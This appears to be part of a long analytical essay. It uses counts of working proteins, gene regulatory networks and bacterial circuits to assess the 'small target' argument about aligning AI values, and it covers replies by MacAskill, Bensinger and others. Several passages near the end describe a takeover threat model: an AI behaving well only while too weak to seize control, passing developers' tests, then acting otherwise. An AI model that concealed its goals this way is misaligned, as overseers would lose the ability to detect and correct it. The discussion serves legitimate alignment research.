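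John Reidhaar-Olson and Robert Sauer took the other approach in 1990. They randomised a few positions at a time in two helices of a protein that switches off genes in the virus lambda by binding to its DNA, then selected the variants that still worked. Many surface positions accepted a wide range of amino acids, while buried positions accepted few. Extrapolating to the whole DNA-binding domain of 92 amino acids, they estimated that about 10^57 sequences would work, or 1 in 10^63.

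In 2004, the molecular biologist Douglas Axe, who became a prominent advocate of intelligent design, studied part of an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin. He started with a weakly active variant and randomised four groups of ten amino acids, keeping the fold's pattern of hydrophobic and polar positions. From the share of variants that still had some activity, he estimated that about 1 in 10^64 sequences with that pattern would work. After allowing for the rarity of suitable patterns and for other folds that might do the same job, he concluded that as few as 1 in 10^77 sequences may perform a particular function.

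| Estimate | What counted as working | Amino acids | Share | Bits | Bits per amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keefe and Szostak | Binding ATP, with any structure | 80 | 1 in 10^11 | 37 | 0.5 |
| Reidhaar-Olson and Sauer | Keeping the function of a DNA-binding domain | 92 | 1 in 10^63 | 209 | 2.3 |
| Axe | Performing a particular enzyme's function, with any fold of similar size | about 150 | 1 in 10^77 | 256 | 1.7 |

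Differences in length explain little of the gap. A longer protein is a smaller target only if its function depends on the extra positions, and a protein of 80 amino acids may need only some of them to bind ATP. The DNA-binding domain is slightly longer than Keefe and Szostak's proteins, but its target is 172 bits smaller.

The definition of a working protein matters much more. Binding one small molecule in a test tube is easier than folding into a stable enzyme that speeds up a reaction inside a cell. Chaput and Szostak, in *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability*, report that one of the ATP binders, even after further selection for strong binding, was not soluble enough for them to study its physical properties. It had counted as working in the original experiment, but many definitions of a working protein would exclude it. A random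 collection of 10^13 proteins will also probably contain no examples of a function much rarer than 1 in 10^13, so this method's successes are weak evidence of how rare other functions are.

The choice of starting point also introduces a bias. A random collection can include unrelated sequences that do the same job in different ways, whereas experiments on one protein measure how well a single evolved solution tolerates changes. Axe tried to correct for this by allowing for other folds, but he estimated the correction rather than measuring it.

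His extrapolation is also very sensitive to error. He took local measurements at 40 of about 150 positions and extended them to the rest. If the true success rate for each group of ten positions were ten times higher, the estimate for 150 positions would be 10^15 times higher.

Arthur Hunt, a plant biologist, criticised the use of a weakly active variant. Such an enzyme has little activity to spare, so a little more damage can make its activity undetectable in the experiment. A normal enzyme would tolerate many of the same changes. Axe replied that he chose the variant for this reason. A fully active enzyme can tolerate damage to ten positions but might not survive similar damage throughout the protein, so testing it would make working sequences seem too common. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither shows how far the estimate is from the true value. Randomising many more positions at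 once would give better evidence, but working variants would soon become too rare to find.

The lattice model gives some idea of the size of the error. Li and colleagues compared the true number of sequences for each shape with an estimate that, like the one from versatilities, treats positions as independent. The estimate was about 3.5 times too high for the most designable shape and far too high for less designable shapes, because a change that is harmless in one sequence may be harmful in another. Reidhaar-Olson and Sauer's extrapolation makes a similar assumption, so their working sequences may be even rarer than they estimated.

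More recent measurements suggest that tolerance varies less between related proteins than this might imply. In 2025, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues measured how more than 500,000 single substitutions affect the abundance of over 500 human protein domains. They found the effects on stability were largely the same in related domains. This supports extrapolating from one protein to its relatives, but not to sequences outside the family.

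### Complete maps of small regions

Biologists can avoid extrapolation by changing only a few positions and testing every combination. Anna Podgornaia and Michael Laub did this in 2015 with PhoQ, a bacterial protein that passes signals to another protein, PhoP. Four positions in PhoQ largely determine whether it recognises PhoP. Podgornaia and Laub made all 20^4 = 160,000 combinations of amino acids at these positions and found that 1,659 worked, which is about 1%, or 6.6 bits.

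If these combinations were scattered at random, each would have on average about 0.8 working neighbours out of 76, slightly too few for a large network by Maynard Smith's condition. Podgornaia and Laub found that the effect of a substitution often depends on the amino acids at the other three positions. The genetic code restricts movement further, because a single change to DNA can turn an amino acid into only some of the others. Natural versions of PhoQ use far fewer combinations than worked in the experiment, and Podgornaia and Laub think this is partly because there are too few usable paths between working combinations.

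In 2023, Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues mapped a landscape of more than 260,000 variants of an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine letters of the enzyme's gene, which specify three amino acids, and measured how well bacteria with each variant grew in the drug. The landscape had 514 peaks, meaning variants that no single mutation could improve. Many paths led to the highest peaks through mutations that each increased fitness, so populations could reach them without getting stuck on lower ones. Which peak a population reached depended heavily on chance.

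This is evidence for a stricter kind of connection than a neutral network provides, because every step has to improve growth, not just preserve it. But only three amino acids change along these paths, and the rest of the enzyme already works. The PhoQ map is also local, and its 1% is a share of the combinations at four positions in a working protein, not of all protein sequences.

Working protein sequences are numerous even by Axe's estimate. If 1 in 10^77 sequences of 150 amino acids performs a given function, about 10^118 sequences do. They don't take up a large share of the space for a particular enzyme function, and they do for simple binding only in the loose sense that a test-tube search can find them, though they are rare. There is good evidence that sequences near a known working protein are connected, but no experiment has shown whether those 10^118 sequences would form one network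 or a vast number of separate ones.

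## Whether a stricter definition of the outcome breaks the region apart: gene regulatory networks

A stricter definition of a working protein makes the target far smaller, but nobody can count sequences well enough to find out whether it also breaks the target into pieces. Gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off, offer a better test. In simple models, a computer can count all the networks that produce a chosen outcome, then count again under a stricter definition of that outcome.

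### From a start state to an end state

Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, studied a model in which the genotype is a table of interactions. The entry w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i. It is positive if j activates i, negative if j represses i, and zero if j has no effect on i. In the simplest version, the state S of a gene is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. At each step the model adds up the influences on gene i,

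w_i1 × S_1 + w_i2 × S_2 + … + w_iN × S_N

and switches the gene on if the sum is positive or off if it is negative. All the genes change at once, and the process repeats.

A network works if it starts from one given pattern of on and off genes and settles into another given pattern. Suppose a network has two genes, only gene 1 is on at the start, and the target is to have both on. If gene 1 activates itself and gene 2, and gene 2 affects neither, both genes are on after one step and stay on. If gene 2 instead represses gene 1 more strongly than gene 1 activates itself, gene 1 switches off at the next step and the network fails. In an embryo, signals from outside the network set the start pattern, and other genes respond to the pattern it settles into.

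N genes have 2^N possible on/off patterns, so a random network should settle into a particular one with a probability of about 2^−N at most. Ciliberti and colleagues therefore argue that the fraction of networks that work shrinks exponentially as the number of genes grows, and their counts agree. With 4 genes and 8 interactions, fewer than 0.5% of networks work. With 20 genes and 200 interactions, the fraction is 5.1 × 10^−9, a target of 27.5 bits. The pattern of the 20 genes accounts for 20 of these bits. The other 7.5 probably reflect random networks that never settle into any steady pattern, which the 2^−N estimate leaves out.

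Working networks are therefore rare, but few are isolated. For networks of 5 genes with 6 or 7 interactions, Ciliberti and colleagues listed all 37,338 that work, out of 63 million. A random walk that started from one of these and changed one interaction at a time, without leaving the working set, reached all the others. With 6 genes, only 0.2% of working networks had no working neighbour, whereas at least 98.8% would have none if the same number were scattered at random. With 12 genes, 99.8% of working networks belonged to a single connected piece. The main exceptions were small networks with only one or two interactions per gene, some of which were isolated.

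For larger networks, which are too numerous to list, they picked pairs of working networks and tried to walk from one to the other through working networks only. They succeeded for more than 99% of pairs. The true share of connected pairs may be higher, because a path may exist even where the attempt failed.

Robustness varies widely within a connected piece. Among working networks of 20 genes, the share of single changes that preserve the outcome ranges from 0.3% to 98%. A lineage that starts with a fragile network can therefore reach a very robust one in small steps without losing the outcome.

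### Requiring every step

Many biological processes, such as cell division, have to go through a series of stages in the right order. A simplified model of budding yeast represents the control of division with 11 molecules, each active (1) or inactive (0), and 34 interactions between them. From the signal to divide, the model passes through 13 states until it reaches a resting state. Boldhaus and Klemm (2009), in *Regulatory networks and connected components of the neutral space*, counted a network as working only if it goes through all 13 states in order.

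Each of the 121 entries in the table can be −1, 0 or +1, so there are 3^121 possible networks, or about 5.4 × 10^57. About 5.11 × 10^34 of them work, which makes the target 76 bits. This target is much smaller than the one for the 20-gene networks of Ciliberti and colleagues, although there are fewer genes. But it is larger than one might expect from the 132 on/off values that the 12 transitions specify, as each value accounts for little more than half a bit on average. Many of these requirements overlap, because a molecule often stays in the same state for several steps and one interaction can help to produce several transitions.

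No computer could test 10^57 networks one by one. Lau, Ganguli and Tang (2007), in *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics*, obtained the count by treating each molecule separately. A molecule's next state depends only on its own row of the table, which lists the influences on it, and on the current states of the molecules, which the required sequence specifies. Each molecule has only 3^11 = 177,147 possible rows, so a computer can test them all, count those that give the right state at every step, and multiply the 11 counts. The total implies an average of about 1,400 working rows per molecule.

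Lau and colleagues also found ten interactions that every working network must have. For example, the cycle begins with the protein Cln3 active and every other molecule in its resting state, and two more proteins switch on at the next step. Only Cln3 can have activated them, so a network missing either of these interactions can't work.

If each mutation changes one entry, the working networks fall into about 4.7 × 10^8 separate pieces. The number is large because it is a product over the 11 rows, so it does not imply extreme fragmentation. If the working versions of each row form about six pieces, that alone gives hundreds of millions of combinations.

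The solutions for a single row can be disconnected. Suppose a molecule receives signals only from A and B, and must keep its current state, on or off, whenever both are active. In the yeast model, it stays on if its sum is zero or more and stays off if its sum is zero or less. The influences of A and B must therefore cancel, which leaves three solutions: 0 and 0, +1 and −1, or −1 and +1. Any two of these differ in both entries, so no single change leads from one to another. But if the molecule can also activate itself, the influences of A and B can add up to −1 without switching it off. This additional adjustable entry connects all three solutions, much as spare genes restored connections in toyLIFE.

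The piece that contains the real yeast network has 5.66 × 10^25 members, about one in 900 million of the networks that work. For a blind search, this piece is a target of 106 bits, compared with 76 bits for all working networks. Some of its members differ from the real network in 77 of the 121 entries, so a lineage could change almost two thirds of its interactions while keeping the whole cycle intact, and still never reach the vast majority of working networks. Boldhaus and Klemm found that the networks it can reach have fewer interactions on average than the rest and recover better from disturbances.

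These counts depend on the rule that combines the influences as well as on the outcome. *Boolean networks with veto functions* (2014) replaces the sum with a rule under which any active inhibitor forces a molecule off. For budding yeast, 1.15 × 10^28 networks work under this rule, compared with 1.6 × 10^33 under the paper's version of the summing rule. For fission yeast, the two rules give nearly equal counts. No general correction seems possible, so the accuracy of an estimated fraction depends on the accuracy of the model.

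### Do added requirements cause the splitting?

Boldhaus and Klemm noticed that their result contrasts with the connected networks of Ciliberti and colleagues, who specified only the start and end states. They proposed that additional requirements split the working set into disconnected pieces. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models also treat inactive genes and ties differently, so the additional requirements may not be the only cause of the contrast. Some evidence also comes from Ciliberti and colleagues, who found that the working set was more often disconnected when they required a network to produce several end states from several start states. Even then, one giant piece still dominated as the number of genes grew.

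Payne and Wagner (2013), in *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits*, tested the idea in a model small enough to examine completely. Each circuit has three genes. For each gene, a table gives its next state for all eight on/off combinations of the three genes, so the genotype has 24 binary digits and there are 16,777,216 circuits. A function is a pair of states, and a circuit performs it if it settles in the second state after starting in the first. A circuit with several functions settles into a different state from each of several starting states, as a real circuit may do in different tissues.

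The circuits that perform one given function always form a single connected network, but those that perform two to six given functions often split into separate pieces. For three functions, only 16% of these sets of circuits are connected, and some break into more than 20 pieces. Each of the most common functions is found in one circuit in eight, and each additional function divides the largest possible set by eight. At most 262,144 circuits share any two functions and at most 32,768 share any three, so k functions are a target of at least 3k bits.

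| Model | Required outcome | Bits | In one piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciliberti and colleagues, 5 genes | One end state from one start | 10.7 | Yes |
| Ciliberti and colleagues, 20 genes | One end state from one start | 27.5 | Almost entirely |
| Boldhaus and Klemm, 11 molecules | All 13 states in order | 76 | No, about 4.7 × 10^8 pieces |
| Payne and Wagner, 3 genes | One end state from one start | 3 or more | Yes |
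| Payne and Wagner, 3 genes | Three end states from three starts | 9 or more | In 16% of cases |

Requiring a second function can separate circuits that share the first. Write each state as three digits, and suppose a circuit must go from 011 to 000. Some circuits go there directly, while others pass through 111. In a circuit that passes through 111, a mutation to the table entry for 011 can change the next state from 111 to 011, 101 or 110. A circuit that stays at 011 never reaches 000, but one that moves to 101 or 110 still works if the table leads from there to 000. Now suppose the circuit must also go from 101 to 110. A circuit that enters either of these states then ends at 110, so every mutation to the entry for 011 destroys the first function. As a result, no series of single mutations can link the circuits that pass through 111 with those that go directly to 000 while keeping both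 functions.

The second function splits the set because it uses up the detours that the first one needed. A still stricter definition that specified the whole route would undo the split. Each state along the route would fix three of the 24 digits and the remaining digits would be free, so the working circuits would form one connected network. A stricter definition therefore doesn't always break the region apart. In this model, a requirement can split the working set when there are several ways to meet it, and can reconnect what remains when it allows only one way.

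Fragmentation also stops increasing once few circuits are left. It is greatest when three functions are required, and requiring eight leaves only one circuit, so no fragmentation is possible.

The splits affect which functions a lineage can evolve. Payne and Wagner considered every order in which a circuit might acquire a set of functions. For 43% of sets of three functions, at least one order can leave the circuit in a piece from which it cannot reach the next function. For sets of six, the figure is 94%. Double mutations help little, since fewer than 1% of pairs of circuits in different pieces are only two mutations apart.

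### When strengths can vary continuously

The yeast networks split partly because each interaction could take only three values. Boldhaus and Klemm point out that if the strengths could vary continuously, the working set would be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two working networks contains only working networks. The proof is short. For molecule i at a given step, let h(A) be the sum of influences in network A. The required states are fixed in advance, so h depends linearly on the strengths, and a mixture of two networks A and B in proportions λ and 1 − λ has the sum

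h(mixture) = λh(A) + (1 − λ)h(B)

If both networks work, h(A) and h(B) both have the sign that the step requires, and so does their mixture.

Each additional required state adds more conditions of the same kind, and the region that meets them all is still convex. Stricter requirements can therefore shrink the working region in this model but never split it. This argument holds only if the definition specifies the states between the start and the end. Otherwise, networks could take different routes, and the working set would consist of one convex region for each route, and these regions might not touch. The argument also does not apply to ordinary neural networks, because training specifies their outputs but not the states of their inner units.

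Convexity also doesn't determine a region's size. In the example of the molecule that must keep its state, the influences of A and B must cancel exactly. With continuous strengths, the solutions form a line along which one influence rises as the other falls. The line is connected but has no area, so randomly chosen strengths have zero probability of falling on it. Boldhaus and Klemm call the continuous limit chemically unrealistic.

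### Stripes in a fly embryo

More realistic models use chemical concentrations that change smoothly over time. The best-known example is of the fruit fly's segment polarity genes, which maintain a pattern of stripes in the embryo for about three hours. In 2000, von Dassow and colleagues modelled this network in a repeating row of four cells. Chaves, Sontag and Sengupta (2007), in *Shape, size and robustness*, report that the model has around 50 parameters, almost all of them unknown, and that 1,192 of 240,000 random settings produced the right stripes, which is about 1 in 200, or less than 8 bits.

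If the parameters acted independently, each would have to work over about 90% of its range to give this result. Fifty requirements can leave a large target when each is easy to meet, as in the calculation about tolerance in human values. The outcome is also fairly coarse, because the model has to put each gene's activity in the right cells but not match exact concentrations.

The network's wiring matters far more than most of its parameter values. In an earlier version of the model, no setting worked. The gene *engrailed* has to be active on only one side of the cell that produces the signal Wingless, and in that version Wingless alone controlled it. Chaves and colleagues proved that Wingless reaches the cells on both sides in equal amounts, whatever the parameters, so it cannot switch *engrailed* on in one and leave it off in the other. The version that works for 1 in 200 settings adds two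 links. One represses *engrailed*, and without it no setting can produce the stripes. The other lets *wingless*, the gene for the signal, activate itself, which makes the network much more robust. *The topology of the regulatory interactions predicts the expression pattern* (Albert and Othmer, 2003) reproduced the pattern in a model that has only on/off states and no adjustable rates.

Chaves and colleagues object to using the fraction as a measure of robustness, because a region can fill a good share of parameter space and still be so narrow in places that a small disturbance leads out of it. With two parameters that each range from 0 to 1, a square with sides of 0.1 and a strip 1 long and 0.01 wide have the same area. Moving a point by 0.02 across the strip always takes it outside, but the same move usually keeps it inside the square. They suggest measuring how quickly a random walk leaves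 the region, which depends mostly on the region's narrowest directions.

This problem grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a network has 50 parameters and produces the outcome whenever all of them are in the lower 90% of their ranges. Then in about 43% of working settings, at least one parameter is so close to its limit that raising it by 1% of its range would lose the outcome. A box with many dimensions has much of its volume near its boundary, even when each side is wide.

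Ma, Lai and colleagues (2006), in *Robustness and modular design of the Drosophila segment polarity network*, studied how the fraction of parameter settings that work depends on the wiring. They reduced the fly network to three components, examined all 14,348,907 wirings that their rules allowed, and tried 100 random parameter settings on each. Only about 1% of the wirings produced the stripes with at least one setting. Most of these rarely did so, but a few worked very often. The simplified version of the earlier fly model worked for 47% of settings, but it includes the self-activation of *wingless*, which has no biological support. An alternative wiring without this interaction worked for 36%.

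A stricter definition of the outcome also required the same setting to reproduce the altered stripes of two mutant flies. About a third of the working settings for the alternative wiring passed, or roughly 12% of all settings, but none of those for the earlier wiring did. The two wirings had been targets of similar size before this test, so the fraction of settings that work under a loose definition does not predict the fraction under a stricter one.

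Ma and colleagues also broke the task into three parts. The first two require each of two components to be able to stay either on or off, and the third requires the two to activate each other across the boundary between cells. Wirings that work often combine one module for each part. The fraction for a combination is close to the product of the fractions for its modules, so their bits roughly add. Payne and Wagner found the same approximate rule for circuits with several functions, though it became less accurate as the number of functions increased.

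### Circuits built in bacteria

All these results come from models, but Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues built 19 three-gene circuits in the bacterium *E. coli* (*Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, 2023). Each gene could repress the others with short guide RNAs that block a chosen stretch of DNA. The bacteria grew at different concentrations of a sugar, and a circuit worked if one of two coloured proteins, green or blue, was most abundant at intermediate concentrations. Plotted against sugar concentration, the protein's abundance forms a stripe like those in embryos.

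The team moved from one circuit to the next by adding, removing or changing the strength of a repression, or by changing the strength of a gene's promoter. They found chains of circuits that kept the green stripe, others that kept the blue one, and single changes that turned green into blue. The order of changes sometimes mattered. One blue circuit stayed blue when the team added a repression and then strengthened an existing one, but the reverse order passed through a circuit that made no stripe.

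Nineteen circuits are too few to estimate what fraction make each kind of stripe, so Santos-Moreno and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to some of their data, checked it against other circuits, and used it to predict what all 1,873,152 circuits that their parts could make would do. The model predicts that about 80% make no stripe, 10% make a green one and 10% a blue one. Each colour is therefore a target of only 3.3 bits, and the model also predicts that the circuits for each colour form a single connected network. There is some reason to trust the model, because it correctly predicted how to turn one of the blue circuits green.

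Although one circuit in five works, working circuits are hard to reach from most of the others. A random walk from a circuit without a stripe took a median of 12 changes to reach one with a stripe, whereas independent random draws would have an even chance of finding one within about four draws. Failed circuits cluster together, as working ones do, so most changes to a failed circuit produce another failure.

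Whether the stripe networks are connected also depends on what counts as one change. Santos-Moreno and colleagues treated the replacement of a 20-letter guide RNA as a single mutation, but if a bacterium changed those letters one at a time, some of the intermediate versions might not work. They also counted all stripes of the same colour as one phenotype, even though the stripes differed in height, position and symmetry. A definition that required one particular shape would exclude many of these circuits, and they did not test whether the rest would still be connected.

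## Whether a small fraction matters when the search is guided

The fraction of the space that a target occupies is the chance that a single random draw hits it. Evolution and AI training are guided searches. Selection keeps the variants that work, and training adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve a score. Several critics of the small-target argument therefore reply that a target's size is a poor guide to the chance that such a search will hit it.

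### Aiming and missing

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill replied that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this tells us little about his chances if he is aiming at it. He accepts that the best futures are a narrow target, as he and Moorhouse argued in *No Easy Eutopia*. That essay's sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that such futures are therefore very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because of natural selection.

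Such considerations led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. In an earlier book he had put it at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. Forethought also thinks humanity is unlikely to reach a mostly-great future if nobody is trying to.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges compares the small-target argument to a creationist one. Creationists count the possible proteins or genomes, point out that almost none of them work, and conclude that the working ones could not have arisen by chance. SE Gyges argues that they overlook two facts. Although mutation is random, selection is not, so useful changes accumulate over the generations. Also, most things that work resemble other things that work. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could easily make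 one from the other, although either would be very unlikely to arise from scratch.

SE Gyges finds the same reasoning in Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing worthwhile. Developers train AI systems mostly on human data, and each new system resembles earlier ones, so the systems' goals are not randomly generated.

The comparison is fair to any version of the argument that infers a small probability directly from a small fraction, but it doesn't answer the version whose third premise is that training fails to supply the missing bits. Observation also can't refute the small-target argument as it can the protein calculation. Working proteins exist, so a calculation that makes them practically impossible must be missing something, but nobody has yet seen an AI that is capable enough to determine the future and also has good values.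 SE Gyges also concedes that a training objective with no human values in it would teach few of them, and that many values concerning humans are bad for humans.

In *Against Muddling Through*, Rogero replies that if MacAskill is aiming a musket at a target somewhere beyond the Moon, he can confidently predict a miss. Rogero grants that the complexity of human values does not show which goals an AI will acquire, but he thinks it shows how precise the aim must be. He also thinks no laboratory has a training signal that would reliably produce a motive to work out what people value and act on it. He doubts that human ratings, a written constitution, debates between AIs in front of a human judge, or supervision by weaker AIs would be enough.

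He also expects developers to make faster progress on competence than on goodness, even if they spend equally on both, because systems optimised for solving problems tend to get better at it. One possible reason is that almost any task tests competence, but few reveal why an AI behaved well.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger makes the related argument that the link between what training rewards and what a much smarter AI finally pursues is "complex and contingent by default". MacAskill responded that he did not see how anyone could be so confident that all current work on the problem would prove insufficient. He puts the risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and does not claim that developers can already aim training well enough. Both accept that developers are aiming at a target, but they disagree about how accurately.

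### Fifty positions and a scorer

A simple model shows how much it matters how well a search is guided. In the earlier example, a sequence has 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, and 50 positions must each hold one particular letter while the others are free. Drawing sequences at random takes about 4^50, or 10^30, tries on average to find one that qualifies.

Now add a scorer, a rule that rates each sequence by how many of the 50 fixed positions are right. The search starts from a random sequence. In each try, it picks one of the 100 positions at random, changes the letter there to one of the other three, and keeps the change unless the score falls. If m fixed positions are still wrong, the chance that a try corrects one of them is

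(m/100) × (1/3) = m/300

so the next correction takes 300/m tries on average. A random sequence has about 37 of the 50 positions wrong, which gives a total of about

300 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/37) ≈ 300 × 4.2 ≈ 1,300

tries. The first correction takes about 8 tries and the last takes about 300.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) makes a similar calculation about evolution, using a combination lock based on an example by Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters, which must spell a phrase from *Hamlet*. At one random guess per second, the phrase would take about 10^25 years to appear. If each wheel stays in place once it is right, it takes about ten minutes. Making more blind guesses helps much less than keeping the right letters. A billion blind guesses can be expected to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion people making a billion guesses each could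 expect to find one of only about 12.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, apply the same idea to a genome in which 20,000 genes each need a better version. They assume that each gene has a 1 in 40 chance of finding one in each round of mutation. Getting all the better versions in the same round would take about 10^32,041 rounds on average, but about 414 rounds are enough if selection keeps each better version once it arises. (The paper gives 10^34,040, which does not match its own assumptions, and 390, which leaves out a constant term in its formula.)

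In these models, a complicated target takes no longer to find than a simple one. Arthur notes that any sequence of 23 letters is equally hard to reach from a random start, whether or not it has a pattern. The scorer has to contain the target's complexity, because the lock can only hold the right letters in place if its mechanism already contains the phrase. The environment acts as the scorer in nature, but in AI training developers have to provide the scoring signal.

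The scorer can be poor in some respects and still work. In Arthur's slowest version of a guided search, the positions can only be corrected in one fixed order. Each wrong position then takes 300 tries, and the total is about 11,000, still negligible next to 10^30.

Leaving positions out of the score has a different effect. Suppose the scorer ignores 5 of the 50 fixed positions. The search gets the other 45 right in about 1,200 tries, as easily as before, but it keeps every change at the five ignored positions, whether good or bad. If the map has no bias, each of these has a 1/4 chance of being right, so the chance that all five are right is 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Searching longer doesn't help. The sequence gets all five right about once every 20,000 tries, but the score doesn't change when this happens, and another change spoils one of them about 20 tries later.

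A scorer that stops rewarding improvement too early is worse. Suppose it covers all 50 positions but gives the maximum score to any sequence with at least 45 right. Up to five errors can remain, at any positions, and after a long search the chance that all 50 are right is about 1 in 534 million.

| What raises the score | Tries until the score stops rising | Chance that all 50 are right long afterwards |
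|---|---|---|
| Each of the 50 positions | about 1,300 | 1 |
| Each of the 50, in one fixed order | about 11,000 | 1 |
| Each of 45 positions, with 5 ignored | about 1,200 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Each position, until any 45 are right | about 600 | 1 in 534 million |
| Only having all 50 right at once | more than 10^30 | 1 |

The full target is 100 bits. A scorer that covers 45 positions supplies 90 of them, and the other 10 must come from the starting point, the map's bias, or chance.

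The five ignored positions can end up right if they are right in the first sequence and the search doesn't change them. A search that accepts only changes that raise the score would leave them alone, and would take no longer. The search described above also accepts changes that don't affect the score, so it would overwrite each ignored position about a dozen times before it finished. SE Gyges is right that developers start from existing systems and not from a random point, but later training may not preserve what they start with.

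The map's bias can help or hurt the search. If the right letter turns up nine times in ten at each of the five ignored positions, all five are right 59% of the time, but if it turns up one time in ten, the chance is 1 in 100,000. In simulations of RNA, bias can decide the outcome even against large differences in fitness, an effect called the "arrival of the frequent".

*The big picture of alignment talk part 1* similarly describes the central challenge as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow the search to solutions compatible with them. In the model, a training signal can supply nearly all of these bits and the search still usually misses the target. But the model may make the problem look harder than it is, because it counts any error as failure. If a sequence with 45 correct positions were good enough, a signal that ignored the other five would do no harm, so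 the result depends on how fragile human values are.

Forethought gives an example of something a scorer could easily leave out. People who disagree about what makes a life go well mostly agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. Forethought expects this agreement to break down when technology lets people optimise for much more specific goals. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might look very different from one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. A training signal that rewarded only these shared goods would not determine which of the two lives an AI promoted.

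The No Free Lunch theorems also bear on where the bits come from. They state that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. SE Gyges replies that optimisation works in practice because real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. That seems right, but it also means that a method succeeds because it suits the problem, so its success at one target is good evidence about another only if the two have similar structure.

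### What a connected path adds

A search that makes small changes and rejects any that lower the score needs a path along which the score never falls, even if its scoring is perfect. Under the check-digit rule, for instance, no working sequence has a working neighbour, so a search that had to keep the sequence working could never move. Neutral networks provide such paths, which let a population keep its phenotype while its genotypes change.

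Neutral networks do not give a search any direction. Computer scientists study an extreme case called the needle function, in which every string has the same score except one, the target. The neutral network contains every string but the target, and single changes connect all of it. Even so, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) explains that no method can beat exhaustive search, because the search gets no useful feedback until it finds the target. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes the search as an undirected random walk, and *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) notes that there is no natural drift on such a plateau.

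A narrow plateau is less of an obstacle. If the score leads to within k changes of the best string of n binary digits and is flat from there until the best string, the time needed grows roughly as n^k. For 100 digits, that is on the order of 10,000 tries when k is 2 and 10 billion when k is 5. So a search can cross a narrow plateau by wandering if the score rises at the target, which it does not do in the model with five ignored positions.

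The same distinction applies to the hope that AI will be safer if it advances gradually. MacAskill pictures people first aligning systems somewhat weaker than themselves, then using those systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. SE Gyges finds it hard to see how incremental steps could suddenly go wrong unless researchers misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand their current systems.

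Bensinger answers with the example of a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but tests on a general who is too weak for a coup may not show what he will do when he is strong enough. In the model, small steps preserve the properties that the tests measure but do nothing to preserve those that the tests miss. Gradual progress still helps, because it gives developers more chances to find out what their tests miss and start testing for it. How much it helps depends on whether the faults show up while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

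### Named and unnamed outcomes

Evolution is an imperfect example of a search that hits its target, because natural selection keeps whatever works and isn't directed at a particular outcome. Arthur stresses that neither he nor Dawkins claims otherwise. The lock only illustrates how long it might take to reach something complex and improbable, such as an eye, from a simple beginning. Developers who want an AI with good values, however, have chosen the outcome beforehand.

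In the simulation of sticking tiles by Johnston and colleagues, about 13 million shapes shared the highest fitness. Any of them would have counted as a success, so when one took over the population, evolution had not hit a target of 1 in 13 million, or about 24 bits. Those odds would apply if an observer had picked one of the shapes at random beforehand and that same shape had then taken over.

If a search reaches some complex outcome, that is weak evidence that it could reach a particular one specified in advance. When very many complex outcomes count as success, a search will often reach one of them even if it could not reach the specified one.

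Experimenters do specify their outcomes in advance, and their results are more encouraging. Wilson and colleagues, for instance, looked for peptides that bind the protein streptavidin and found them. A guided search can therefore find a rare, prespecified target when the test measures exactly that target. Keefe and Szostak's search for proteins that bind ATP also illustrates the problem of ignored positions. They selected for binding alone, and one of the resulting proteins was poorly soluble.

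The best counterargument is that evolution has often produced the same function more than once, which shows that its results are far from arbitrary. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. An observer who had seen only the first flying insects could have named flight as a future outcome in other animals, and would have been right three times.

The repeated evolution of flight is still limited evidence about human values. Flight helps animals find food and escape predators, so selection rewards it in many environments. Its repeated evolution shows that a search tends to find what its scorer rewards. Features that matter less to selection vary, such as the structure of the wing, which is a surface of feathers in birds and skin stretched between long fingers in bats. Repeated evolution is a reason for optimism if good values are like flight, a broad function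 that training rewards and many different mechanisms can provide. If good values depend on details that training does not reward, the better comparison is wing structure, which varies.

Counting how many times a trait evolved also leaves out the lineages that never evolved it. If 10,000 lineages each had a 1 in 2,500 chance of evolving flight, it would evolve about four times, but any particular lineage would almost certainly not evolve it. If the first AI capable enough to take control determines how the future goes, what matters is the chance that this one attempt succeeds. If many systems share influence and people can replace the ones that turn out badly, a few failures matter less. People also chose flight as an example because it evolved repeatedly, whereas human language, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once.

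The aircraft in Forethought's other example are a closer parallel, because their designers chose the goal in advance. They could see at once whether a machine had left the ground, and after a crash they could usually build another. The example supports optimism about AI to the extent that developers can test for good values as directly and survive their failures. An AI that behaved well only while it was too weak to take control could pass every test developers ran before it became strong enough to do so.

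## How large and connected the good regions of a neural network's weights are

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common function is ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training searches for good values of the weights. The weights correspond to the genotype, and the function that the whole network computes corresponds to the phenotype.

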